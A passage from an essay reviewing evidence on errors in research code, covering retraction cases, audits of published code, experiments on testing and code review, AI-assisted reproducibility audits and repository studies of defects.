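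Popular accounts often blame the whole result on this formula. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2014), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, calculated average growth of 2.2% instead of −0.1%. They attributed only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference to the spreadsheet error. Nearly all the rest came from two choices about the data:

- Reinhart and Rogoff left out several early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand.
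- They averaged growth within each country first, then gave every country equal weight, however many years of high debt it had.

Together, these choices gave New Zealand a large influence. It had only one high-debt year left in the data, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That year counted as much as Britain's 19 high-debt years, in which growth averaged 2.4%.

Counting the countries in the average would have exposed the wrong row range. But correcting the formula alone would have raised the result only to about 0.2%, far below the 2.8% that Reinhart and Rogoff reported for countries with debt between 60% and 90% of national income. Economists can argue for weighting countries equally, because 19 years in one country aren't 19 independent observations. They need to debate that choice openly, and no software test can settle it. Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the spreadsheet error but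 stood by their conclusion.

A bug also received too much attention after Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson published *Cluster failure* (2016), a study of software for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Researchers use fMRI to look for clusters of neighbouring points in the brain that become active during a task. The software estimates how large a cluster must be to be unlikely to arise by chance.

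Eklund and colleagues took scans of 499 healthy people at rest and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task. Any task-related activity the software found was therefore false. The three most common packages should have produced false findings in 5% of analyses, but with some settings the rate reached 70%.

During this work, the researchers found a 15-year-old bug in 3dClustSim, a program in the AFNI package. The program searched too small an image when it estimated how large chance clusters could be, which made weak results look significant. AFNI's developers fixed the bug in May 2015. The other two packages, SPM and FSL, also produced far too many false findings, even though they didn't have this bug.

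The main problem was the statistical assumption that the similarity between neighbouring points fades with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it fades more slowly, so chance produces larger clusters than the software allows for. A reviewer who only compared the code with its specification would have missed this, because the specification contained the assumption. Running the software on data with no real effect exposed the problem in all three packages.

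### How errors come to light

The times in this table run from publication, or from the bug's introduction in the case of 3dClustSim, until someone identified the fault.

| Case | Approximate time | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| COPD trial | Under 1 year | The authors found it themselves |
| Henson and Darby | Under 1 year | The authors analysed the same data further |
| Chang's structures | 5 years | Another laboratory published a conflicting structure |
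| Willoughby and Hoye's scripts | 5 years | A student tried to verify earlier results |
| Supercooled water | 5 years | A rival group obtained the code |
| Reinhart and Rogoff | 3 years | A student examined the spreadsheet |
| 3dClustSim | 15 years | Researchers tested the software on data with no real effect |

Most of these errors were found because someone reused the data or code, or tried to explain a conflicting result. Retraction Watch describes other such cases, including that of the psychologist Mitch Brown, who found a mistake in his code while preparing a follow-up to a 2021 paper. An error has few chances to be found if nobody reuses the code or questions the result.

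Five of the seven faults occurred in preparing or selecting data, as researchers recoded groups, filled in variables, converted measurements, read files or chose rows. The other two, in the supercooled water code and 3dClustSim, were in the main calculation. Researchers should therefore check data handling at least as carefully as the model or statistics. However, the pattern may be partly misleading, because a swapped label is easier to prove and explain in a retraction notice than a subtle numerical fault.

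The survival times are also biased because they include only errors that someone found. An error from 2001 that is still hidden has already lasted longer than any in the table. Prominent papers attract more scrutiny, and groups that share their data and code make their mistakes easier to find. A field may have many known errors because its researchers check their work more often.

These cases also don't show how many checks a careful researcher would have needed. The table or count that would have exposed a bug is easy to name in hindsight, but the original authors would have had to choose it from dozens of plausible checks, most of which would have found nothing. Seven cases are equally compatible with serious errors in one paper in 100 or one in five, because nobody knows how many comparable papers contain undiscovered errors. To estimate that rate, researchers have to examine code they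 have no particular reason to suspect.

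## Audits of published code and how often they find errors

An audit takes a defined set of papers or code repositories and reruns or inspects the code, whether or not anyone suspects a mistake. Auditors can find three different problems:

- The code does not run.
- The code runs but gives numbers that differ from the published ones.
- The code contains an error that changes the conclusion.

One of these problems can easily occur without the others. If the refusal-rate script reads its prompts from a folder on the author's laptop, it stops immediately on any other computer, although the published rate may be right. The version with the apostrophe bug runs on any computer but reports the wrong rate, so an audit that only reruns code would pass it and fail the first script.

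### Code that does not run

*A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic, Lau and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 2,000 sets of data and code from the Harvard Dataverse, a public repository. Of more than 9,000 files written in R, a statistical programming language, 74% stopped with an error when run in a fresh software environment.

They then cleaned the files with a program. *OpenSAFELY*, a paper about a platform for analysing health records, lists the repairs: removing file paths specific to one computer, standardising the text encoding and loading the libraries the code used. After cleaning, 56% of the files still failed, so about a quarter of the original failures had causes that could be fixed automatically, with no knowledge of the research.

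A smaller audit in ecology, *Functional R code is rare in species distribution and abundance papers*, got all the code to run for 36 of 133 papers, or 27%. Files were missing or misnamed in 45 papers, and 17 relied on outdated packages. This test was stricter than the first run of the Dataverse files, where 26% succeeded, because every script in a paper had to work. If each file independently had a 26% chance of running, a paper with three files would pass about 2% of the time.

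A crash is weak evidence about whether the published finding is right. The published number presumably came from a run that finished on the author's computer. The code may fail elsewhere because the author forgot to include a file or because a library has since changed, and the auditor can't tell from either failure whether the calculation was correct.

Suppose auditors can run the code for 26 of 100 papers and find that two of the 26 contain an error that changes the conclusion. Any number of the other 74 might contain one too, so without further assumptions, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 76%.

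Authors who package their code carelessly may also analyse their data carelessly, so a crash could still be a warning sign. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) provides some evidence. At the STAI-X 2026 conference, AI agents tried to rerun the code behind 133 figures and tables. The agents judged that the authors needed to explain or repair something in 17 of the 85 unsuccessful checks (20%) and three of the 48 successful ones (6%).

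Failure was therefore a weak sign of a problem. Most failures needed no action, often because the experiment exceeded the time limit or the authors had already said they couldn't share some data. Requests to the authors could also be about missing code, so even the 20% figure doesn't measure how often results were wrong.

### Code that runs but gives different numbers

Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, searched a large archive of biomedical papers for links to notebooks. They reran the notebooks automatically and compared the new output with the output stored in each one.

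| Stage | Notebooks |
|---|---|
| Found | 27,271 |
| Written in Python | 22,578 |
| Listed the required software in a standard file | 15,817 |
| All the listed software installed | 10,388 |
| Ran to the end | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results | 879 |
| Gave different results | 324 |

Samuel and Mietchen found different results in 27% of the notebooks that finished running, or 3% of those they reran. Only 3% of all the notebooks reproduced their original results, but this does not mean that the other 97% contained incorrect biomedical findings, because most of them never produced a result to compare.

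A correct notebook can give different numbers when rerun if it draws random samples without a fixed seed or reads a database that has changed, so the 324 differences are not a count of mistakes. The 879 matching notebooks may also contain errors.

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each paper themselves instead of rerunning code automatically. They took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, then excluded eight that needed unavailable data or special hardware. Seven of the remaining 22 shared code and data, and the auditors at least partly reproduced six of them (86%). The other 15 shared only data, so the auditors had to write the code themselves, and they at least partly reproduced five (33%).

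The auditors counted an experiment as reproduced if its numbers matched the paper's, or if different numbers led to the same conclusion. A paper needed only one such experiment to count as partly reproduced. For one paper with 68 experiments, one result agreed with the paper, about seven disagreed, and the auditors ran out of time for the rest. They completed every experiment for only three papers.

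The gap between 86% and 33% is weaker evidence for sharing code than it looks. With only 22 papers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Authors who share code may also be more careful in other ways.

The two rates also measure different things. Auditors who run the original code can reproduce a wrong result. Those who write new code may misunderstand the paper or make a mistake of their own, and so fail to reproduce a correct result. Gundersen and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

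They think the success rates are probably higher than for AI research generally, because they chose highly cited papers. But all the papers predate the checklists that major conferences now use to encourage authors to share code and data, so current papers may do better.

### Errors that change the conclusion

To find mistakes in code that runs, someone usually has to read it. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reported an audit of 110 articles from leading economics and political science journals. Small teams of researchers reran each article's code, looked for mistakes and tried other reasonable analyses, spending an average of 13 working days per article. The later version in Nature, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), gives the same main rates.

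The teams reproduced the published results in about 85% of cases. They fixed file paths and installed missing packages before judging the code, which partly explains why their rate is much higher than the one for the Dataverse files. The other 15% includes incomplete materials, code that failed and code that gave inconsistent numbers, so it doesn't separate the first two problems.

The teams also found coding errors in about 25% of the studies. If 85% of studies reproduced and 25% contained an error, at least 10% must have done both. Some of the errors were serious:

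- Data sets contained duplicate observations on a large scale.
- Code mislabelled the main treatment variable for many or all observations.
- Authors used a different statistical model from the one in their article.

Some of the errors didn't affect the conclusions, and the main text of the Nature article doesn't give the number that did. The 25% is therefore an estimate of how many studies contain a coding error. The share with a wrong conclusion caused by the errors the teams found must be lower.

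Some teams rewrote the analysis in different statistical software. In 23 attempts, they found major differences for three studies and minor differences for ten. Their results come closer to measuring serious errors, but the software itself can also cause differences, and the teams chose which studies to rewrite.

In the article, 72% of the statistically significant results remained significant in the same direction when the teams changed the analysis, for instance by adding control variables. The other 28% is not an error rate, because those results depended on choices that economists can reasonably dispute, and most of those choices involved no bug.

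The sample probably makes published code look better than it is. All the journals require authors to share data and code, and most employ an editor who checks that the code reproduces the results. Most teams chose their own article, but only 3.6% did so because they doubted its main results, so such doubts are unlikely to have raised the error rate much.

The teams probably also missed errors. Only about 30% of the articles came with both the raw data and the code that cleaned them. IZA, the institute that published the working paper, says missing raw data hindered 18% of teams in recoding key variables. Most of the faults in the retractions and corrections described earlier occurred while researchers were preparing or selecting data, and an audit that starts with cleaned data can't find them.

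An error in shared software can affect far more papers than an error in one analysis. The ROUGE metric scores a machine-written summary by the words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) reviewed more than 2,000 publications that used ROUGE and concluded that thousands of papers had relied on non-standard versions of the software with defects that produced incorrect scores.

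Rerunning the program would repeat the wrong score, so an auditor has to compare its scores with those of the original ROUGE software. Grusky couldn't say how many conclusions were wrong, because authors rarely name the version they used. If a defect shifts every model's score by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change. The risk of a wrong conclusion is greatest when authors compare their own score with one that another group calculated using different software.

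### Audits that use language models

Reading code takes days of expert time, so researchers now ask language models to compare papers with their code. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) tested how many known mismatches 22 models could find. To assemble the known mismatches, they collected complaints from GitHub and reports from researchers who had tried to reproduce papers. Models proposed possible mismatches, and people removed those that didn't fit the definition. Two models then checked the rest against the paper and code, and people settled any disagreements between the models.

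The final set had 92 mismatches between paper and code, drawn from 72 papers. In one, the paper describes multiplying a layer's values by one number and adding another, but doesn't mention that the code first squeezes both numbers into the range from 0 to 1. The best models found 43 of the 92 mismatches (46.7%).

This figure measures how well the models find mismatches. It can't be used to estimate how common mismatches are, because every paper in the sample had at least one that somebody had already noticed. Baumgärtner and Gurevych also exclude ordinary bugs, which they treat as separate from mismatches between the code and the paper's description of its method, so the apostrophe bug might not count.

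*ReproRepo* (2026) reports a much higher success rate on an easier task. It collected complaints from GitHub about problems that had prevented people from reproducing 1,149 machine learning papers. Without running any code, the best agent raised at least one related problem for about 90% of the papers. But the problem only had to be close to one of the complaints about a paper, and agents were worse at locating the exact fault. Finding these obstacles to reproduction is also a better indication of whether code will run than of whether its results are right.

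When an agent at the STAI-X conference reported a finding, a second agent reviewed it, and human reviewers then decided which requests to send to authors. They sent 20 requests, concerning ten of the 36 papers, about missing code, crashes and differences between code and paper. Authors replied with explanations or repairs, and reviewers eventually closed all 20 requests, although some of the results had not been fully reproduced.

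Dong and colleagues also reran the audit on those ten papers with and without the authors' notes on what their code could reproduce. The agents flagged 58% of results as needing action with the notes and 72% without them. Whether some results look faulty therefore depends on what an auditor knows about the authors' intentions.

Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in 2026 in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 papers from ICML, a major machine learning conference. Automated judging marked at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers, and at least one as false or contested in 23%.

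The 23% isn't comparable with the 25% of economics and political science studies that contained coding errors. A claim may fail because the participants tested it on a smaller scale or the agent made a mistake. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. The organisers checked the winning entries themselves, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, but automated judging produced the overall rates. Dong and colleagues describe one case in which the organisers withdrew an allegation against a paper after discovering that the agent had compared running times in different units.

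Two-person checks in *ReproBridge* (2026) suggest that such audits go wrong about 8% of the time. The reviewers rejected 33 of the 409 outcomes that agents reported after working with the original code of eight papers. Models do far worse when they have only the manuscript. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which no more than 6.1% of the errors reported by any model were real, which means at least 15 false alarms for each real error. Newer models may do better.

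If serious errors are rare, even an audit with a low false alarm rate can report more false errors than real ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 papers have a wrong conclusion, and an agent finds all 20 but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound papers. It will report 69 papers as faulty, 49 of which are sound. The estimated error rate would be 6.9% instead of 2%, and checking more papers the same way wouldn't correct it. Someone would have to confirm the reported errors, ideally with the authors' help.

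## Controlled experiments on testing and code inspection

Audits can estimate how often published code contains errors, but they give little evidence about which practices prevent those errors. If researchers who test their code make fewer mistakes, the reason may be that they are more careful in general.

Random assignment removes this doubt. If experimenters randomly assign people to read a program or test it, careful people are about equally common in both groups, and a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the technique. The result may still not hold for other people or other programs. These experiments can measure d and c in the cost model, where d is the share of errors a check catches and c is the hours it takes.

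### Reading code and running it

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985; journal version 1987), Basili and Selby compared three ways of finding faults in a small program.

- **Code reading:** The reader has the program and its specification but doesn't run anything. The reader works out what each small block does, combines these into a description of the whole program and compares it with the specification.
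- **Functional testing:** The tester has the specification but not the code, and chooses inputs of every kind it mentions, including those at the limits.
- **Structural testing:** The tester reads the code and chooses inputs that together run every statement, then receives the specification and checks the outputs.

The participants were 42 advanced students, in two groups, and 32 professionals who worked for NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The four programs had 145 to 365 lines each and contained 34 known faults in total. Each participant used every technique once, in random order and on a different program each time. This kept differences in skill from distorting the comparison. Those differences were large, with participants finding anywhere from none to all of a program's faults.

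| Technique | Professionals: faults found per program | Professionals: faults found per hour | First student group: faults per program | Second student group: faults per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 5.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Functional testing | 4.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Structural testing | 3.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

Among the professionals, code reading found about 1.2 more faults per program than the average of the other two techniques, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 1.8. The professionals had expected functional testing to work best. The code readers had also located each fault in the code, while testers still had to search for the cause.

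The students' results were different. In the first group, reading and functional testing did about equally well, and structural testing did worse. In the second group, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Of two experiments from the 1970s, one found functional testing and review by three people equally effective, and the other found reading inferior. Basili and Selby point out that both experiments used different reading methods from theirs.

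In their own method, the reader describes what the code does before judging it. A reader using it on the refusal-rate script would describe the grader as a search for two phrases, one with a straight apostrophe. Such a search clearly would not recognise every refusal.

The techniques also found different faults. Code readers found nearly half of the interface faults, which come from a programmer's wrong assumption about another part of the program, while the two kinds of tester found 31% and 25%. Functional testers found two-thirds of the faults that sent a program down the wrong branch, while code readers and the other testers each found less than half. A researcher with time for two checks should therefore probably read the code once and test it once, instead of doing either twice.

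The tests ran 97% of a program's statements on average, but people whose tests ran more statements didn't find more faults. A test can run every line and still miss a fault, as in the refusal-rate script, where the grader has only one working line and a single reply can run all of it without revealing the apostrophe bug.

The testers' inputs made 68% of the faults visible in the output, but the testers noticed only 70% of those, even though they had a specification to compare the output with. A researcher who doesn't know the right answer would probably notice fewer.

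Participants found half of the faults across all groups and techniques. The professionals also found half but thought they had found 75%. Code readers who thought they had found more faults usually had, but functional testers' estimates were unrelated to their results. A researcher's feeling that few bugs remain in a script they have tested is therefore weak evidence that the script is nearly free of bugs.

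The professionals spent an average of 2 hours 45 minutes on each program, so the cost model's example of a four-hour check that catches half of the errors is realistic for a few hundred lines of code with a clear specification.

### Writing the tests first

In test-driven development (TDD), a programmer writes a test that fails, writes just enough code to pass it, tidies the code and starts again. Each cycle should take about five to ten minutes.

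Some of the largest reported benefits come from a study without random assignment. InfoQ's *Empirical Studies Show Test Driven Development Improves Quality* (2009) describes the 2008 study by Nachiappan Nagappan and three colleagues, who compared each of four teams that used TDD, three at Microsoft and one at IBM, with a similar team that didn't. Before release, the TDD teams' code had 40% to 90% fewer defects for its size. The teams estimated that TDD had added 15% to 35% to initial development time.

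The Microsoft teams in each pair worked on the same product under the same higher-level manager, and they didn't know about the study, so they had no reason to behave differently for the researchers. But the researchers didn't randomly assign teams to use TDD. A team that adopts a demanding practice may already have more skilled or more careful members, or an easier part of the product. With only four pairs, these differences may not cancel out.

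Rafique and Misic (2013), in *The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity*, combined 27 studies and found that TDD improved quality slightly and had little or no effect on productivity. The gain in quality and the loss of productivity were both much larger in the industrial studies than in the academic ones.

TDD's better results with professionals than with students may not be due to the participants, because the studies also differed in what they compared TDD with. According to *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2016), Rafique and Misic found that TDD did better than a traditional process that leaves testing until late, but slightly worse in academic studies where the other group also worked in small steps but wrote each test after the code. The results also differed for larger tasks.

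A trial of test-driven development (TDD) can mislead when the control group hardly tests at all, because it then shows more about having tests than about writing them first. *A Longitudinal Study of the Use of a Test-Driven Development Practice in Industry*, by Sanchez, Williams and Maximilien, mentions an earlier trial whose control group wrote few useful tests. In another trial, from George's *Analysis and Quantification of Test Driven Development Approach*, pairs of professionals using TDD passed 18% more of the final tests but took about 16% longer. George couldn't establish whether TDD or the extra time produced the gain.

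Fucci and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the different parts of TDD. They recorded 39 professionals from two companies during workshops on unit testing, which gave 82 usable records, each of one person doing one task. Participants had four or five hours per task to write a program that steers a vehicle on a grid, write one that keeps score in bowling, or extend one that recommends concerts. Software logged every cycle, from one successful run of the tests to the next. The researchers scored quality by running their own tests on the features each person had attempted.

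People who worked in shorter cycles produced more correct code. A typical cycle of eight minutes rather than 50 was associated with a gain in quality of about 14 percentage points. Cycles of more uniform length were also associated with better quality, though this link was less certain once the researchers accounted for cycle length. The share of cycles that began with a test made no clear difference to quality. Consistent with this, an IBM team that Sanchez and colleagues followed for five years improved its quality while writing tests either before or during coding.

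Fucci and colleagues state that their study is not a controlled experiment, since they couldn't assign people to short or long cycles. Skilled programmers may simply finish each step sooner. A cycle ended only when the tests passed, so anyone stuck on a bug had a long cycle, and poor code may have caused long cycles rather than resulted from them. Their statistical model also didn't adjust for the task, and a harder task could both lengthen cycles and lower scores.

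The evidence against writing tests first is also weaker than it seems. Writing tests first had a correlation of 0.12 with quality, but with 82 records, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.33. The upper end would be a stronger link than the one found for short cycles. Researchers can reasonably write tests before or after the code, but they have no good evidence that the order never matters.

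Even reviews of research on test-driven development (TDD) disagree. Fucci and colleagues describe one review of 32 studies that found a smaller benefit to quality in the most rigorous studies, and another of 41 studies that found a benefit only in the most rigorous ones. *Relevant information in TDD experiment reporting* (2024) attributes some of the conflict to measurement. Experimenters usually score quality by how many of their own acceptance tests a program passes, so a different set of tests can change the result.

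### Ways of reviewing code

Experiments on code review test whether a particular aid helps reviewers find more defects. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (2022), Gonçalves and colleagues gave professional developers three reviews to do. One group worked in its own way, another had a checklist, and the third had a checklist that also guided them through the code. The checklist showed some potential to reduce mental effort, but reviewers who reported more effort did better. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest this may be because participants generally found few defects. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, concludes that checklists help with complex reviews but may worsen simple ones.

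Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*, examined whether reviewers should read the tests before the code. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), reviewers who began with the tests found the same proportion of defects in the main code as other reviewers, and more defects in the tests. Starting with the tests could be useful when a coding agent has written both the tests and the code. The same survey describes an experiment in which large, complex changes made reviewers less effective. Reviewers with better working memory found more of the defects that involve several distant parts of the code.

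*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested whether a language model helps people review code. In the trial, 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of Python and Java programs containing planted problems. Reviewers who started from a model's review found no more of the serious problems than those who worked alone. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2024 and may write more useful reviews. But the design is still good because it measures what people find with the model's help, rather than just what the model finds.

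### How far the results apply to research code

The testing experiments used programs with specifications and known correct output, but researchers often have neither in advance. Fucci and colleagues acknowledge that writing tests first may help people discover missing requirements, a benefit their study couldn't detect because the requirements were fixed from the start. That benefit could matter more in research. For example, a researcher who writes a test for an empty reply has to decide, before the script produces a number, whether that reply counts as a refusal.

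Counting defects is a poor substitute for counting false findings, because a technique that finds more defects overall may still miss the few that affect a study's conclusions. Basili and Selby, for example, counted one fault each for a misspelled error message and for a bug that made a plotting program omit every point with a negative vertical value. In research, the misspelling would be harmless, but the missing points could reverse a conclusion.

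Experiments with short tasks understate the value of tests in some projects. A test may catch a bug that someone introduces months later, but a five-hour experiment includes only the time spent writing the test, not that later benefit. Short tasks are fairly realistic for exploratory code, which may last only an afternoon.

The use of student participants is less of a problem here because many people who write research code are students too. Basili and Selby's professionals were mathematicians, physicists and engineers who wrote software for satellites, so they may resemble researchers more than typical programmers do. A larger difference from research practice is that all participants checked programs written by other people. The results therefore support asking a colleague to read the code more strongly than they support rereading one's own.

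If the Microsoft and IBM results carried over and TDD prevented 40% to 90% of serious silent errors, it would save 22 to 49 hours on a paper's main result, using the cost model's other values. TDD would add 6 to 14 hours if that code took 40 hours to write, so it would be worthwhile. On a first probe that took 10 hours to write, it would save 0.8 to 1.8 hours and add 1.5 to 3.5, so it would be worthwhile only in the most favourable case. Both calculations assume that serious silent errors fall as much as recorded defects do, which the comparison of teams didn't test.

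None of these experiments measured whether participants reached a correct scientific conclusion. Measuring this would require a research question whose answer the experimenters knew and the participants didn't. For example, experimenters could give participants thousands of model replies that other people had already labelled and ask which of two models refuses more often. They would randomly assign some participants to work as usual and others to also write tests or have their code reviewed.

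Everyone should have the same total time, so that those who skip the checks can spend the time saved on more experiments. The experimenters would count the true findings, the false findings and the good ideas wrongly dropped in each group. They could also plant some bugs that push results towards what participants expect and others that push them away. This would test neq1's argument that researchers miss the bugs that confirm their expectations.

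Such an experiment would have to be large. If 20% of researchers normally reached a wrong conclusion and a check halved that rate, the experimenters would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Basili and Selby's experiment had 74 participants in total.

A cheaper version would give everyone code that already contained one serious error. If half of the researchers would find it without an extra check and three-quarters would find it with one, about 55 people per group would be enough. This would measure how well the check works, but not how often researchers make serious errors.

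## Repository studies and surveys of developers

Experiments on testing and review are small, and most last only hours. Version control systems record every change to a program, so researchers can study thousands of real projects over several years. They can see which projects contain tests, who reviewed each change and which files later needed bug fixes.

The main weakness of this evidence is confounding, in which the effect of a team's general care looks like the effect of its tests. Suppose tests prevent no errors, and 100 teams have one project each. Of the 50 careful teams, 10% make a serious error, compared with 30% of the 50 careless teams. Forty of the careful teams write tests, but only ten of the careless teams do. The 50 tested projects then contain 7 serious errors and the 50 untested ones contain 13. Someone who attributed this difference to testing would wrongly conclude that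 tests prevent 46% of serious errors.

Confounding can also make a useful practice look harmful. If reviewers spend most of their time on the riskiest files, the most thoroughly reviewed code may have the most bugs. Researchers adjust for differences they can measure, such as a project's size and age, but version control doesn't record how careful a programmer is.

Repository studies also count only the defects that somebody noticed, so they would miss the apostrophe bug in the refusal-rate script if nobody discovered it.

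### Code review and later defects

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, studied two releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and one release each of VTK and ITK, which process images. They also started with Android and LibreOffice, but dropped them because they could link only 2% of Android's changes and 14% of LibreOffice's to a review.

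For each directory of code, the researchers measured review coverage (the share of changes that someone had reviewed) and participation, which reflects how much reviewers discussed changes instead of just approving them. They then counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. After adjusting for factors such as size and earlier defects, they estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two extra defects per directory, and low participation with up to five.

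Review coverage helped significantly to explain defects in only two of the four releases. This may be partly because three of the releases had few unreviewed changes to study. Developers had reviewed at least 95% of changes in both Qt releases and in ITK. In VTK they had reviewed only 39%, but just 15 of its 170 directories had any defects after release. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), a longer version of the study, added a measure of reviewers' expertise and found that it was also linked to defects.

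Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated the analysis on the original Qt data and found that the review measures added almost no explanatory power. Their model explained 62% of the variation in defects in the first Qt release with the review measures and 61% without them. For the second release, the figures were 66% and 64%. The number of earlier defects, the size of the code and the number of authors were better predictors.

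The apparent effect of review also changed between releases and depended on which of several overlapping measures the researchers kept in the model. The usual length of a review discussion was among the more influential measures in Qt but made no significant difference in Google Chrome, which Krutauz and colleagues added as a second test. They discussed their findings with McIntosh, who said he didn't expect review measures to explain more than the traditional ones.

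A further analysis suggested why the results were unstable. Changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files that had already had many defects, and those files went on to have more. Review had no direct link to later defects in this analysis.

These results weaken the claim that poor review causes defects, but they don't show that review is useless. Poor review may have caused some of the earlier defects, so a model that adjusts for those defects may also remove part of the effect of review. Chrome requires a review of every change, so its data can only be used to compare more thorough reviews with less thorough ones, not to determine what would happen if developers stopped reviewing code.

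Code review also has purposes that defect counts don't measure. For the 2013 study *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft, and classified hundreds of review comments. People mainly wanted reviews to find defects, but the reviews dealt with defects less than they expected. Reviews also had other benefits, including spreading knowledge and keeping teams aware of one another's work. According to McIntosh and colleagues, developers in that study complained that reviewers often picked out minor logic errors instead of discussing deeper design problems.

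For research code, a request to "review my code" may therefore not get the experiment checked. A colleague could suggest a clearer variable name in a script that measures refusal rates without asking whether an empty reply should count as compliance. The author can put that question to the reviewer when requesting the review.

### Code quality and a vendor's figures

*Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022) reports some of the largest benefits of good code. It compares the quality of 30,737 files from 39 commercial codebases with records of defects and of the time developers took to resolve issues. Low-quality code had 15 times as many defects as high-quality code. Issues in low-quality code took 124% more development time to resolve on average, and the maximum time was nine times as long.

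Tornhill works for CodeScene, whose tool supplied the quality scores, so he has a commercial interest in showing that the scores matter. The figures may still be right, but an independent replication with a different tool would be more convincing.

Confounding is a bigger problem than the commercial interest. A difficult task, such as handling payments in 40 currencies, can make code complicated and prone to defects. Defects can also gradually make a file messier if developers patch it in a hurry after every bug report. Cleaning up the worst files would therefore probably prevent much less than fourteen-fifteenths of their defects.

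The time figures are also hard to apply to exploratory code. Developers of a commercial product return to the same files for years, so they have many chances to recover the time they spend improving them, but a researcher who deletes a script within days has no such chance.

### Unit tests in deep learning projects

*Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is the repository study closest to machine learning research. The researchers collected 9,129 projects from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to their code. All of them used the deep learning library TensorFlow and had appeared after 2017. The researchers found no unit tests in 68% of the projects.

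The true share of projects without tests may be higher. Wang and colleagues counted a project as tested if it had a Python file with "test" in its name or path. In machine learning, a file called `test.py` often just measures a trained model's accuracy on held-out data. The study's list of testing frameworks also suggests overcounting. NumPy, a general numerical library, came first, at 78% of the tested projects. Only 15% used Python's standard testing tool, and 10% used pytest, a popular alternative. However, the method missed any checks that researchers wrote inside ordinary scripts.

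In a sample of 363 projects that had tests, more than half had tests for fewer than 30% of their files. Over 70% of the tests covered neural network layers or utility functions, such as those that load data. Tests of loss functions, which calculate the error that training is meant to reduce, were among the rarest.

About half of the test files checked inputs and outputs, often only their type, range or shape. For example, one test checks that a layer returns an array of shape 2 × 5 × 5 × 4. This catches a common kind of mistake, but it would pass even if every number in the array were wrong.

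Wang and colleagues think developers rarely test loss functions because they usually take them from established libraries. But a researcher can use a correct library function in the wrong place. The study describes someone who trained a model to predict match results and got zero loss and 100% accuracy from the start. The loss function first converted the model's outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The model had only one output, so its probability was always 1 and the loss was always 0, whatever the model predicted. The program gave no error message. A test that passed one wrong prediction to the loss function and checked that the loss was above zero would have exposed the mistake.

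Projects with tests had more stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), contributors and pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before merging them into the main code). Maintainers of these projects merged 82.8% of pull requests that included tests and 74.4% of those that didn't.

These correlations give little reason to think that tests caused the success. A popular project has more people to write tests, and its maintainers may refuse changes that lack tests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish causation between testing and popularity. Their outcomes also don't measure correctness, because a project can have thousands of stars and still report a wrong accuracy.

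Wang and colleagues misreport the odds ratio for the two merge rates as 1.113, which is 82.8 divided by 74.4. The odds ratio is about 1.66. They conclude that tests matter more in deep learning than in other software by comparing 1.113 with an odds ratio of 1.059 from an earlier study, so the comparison isn't sound as it stands.

Wang and colleagues suggest that many projects have no tests because researchers care more about results than about testing code. This fits what Wilson and colleagues found among people doing exploratory work alone. Wang and colleagues' study doesn't show whether those researchers are making a mistake, since it didn't compare how often tested and untested projects led to false findings.

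### Speed gains from AI tools

Two recent studies reduce confounding by comparing each project or developer with its own past. Researchers measure how much an outcome changes after a project or developer adopts an AI tool, then subtract the change over the same months among those that didn't adopt it. This removes the effect of stable differences, such as a team's general level of skill, but not the effect of other changes that coincide with adoption, such as hiring two programmers in the same month.

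*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It matched 806 open-source projects that added Cursor configuration files between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first month, adopters added roughly three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months.

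The quality measures, neither of which counts actual defects, stayed worse for longer. Warnings from a tool that checks code for likely problems rose by 30%. Complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to understand, rose by 42%, although the paper's discussion gives this figure as 25%. Much of the increase in both came from the projects having more code. After accounting for size, He and colleagues found no clear increase in warnings and a 9% increase in complexity.

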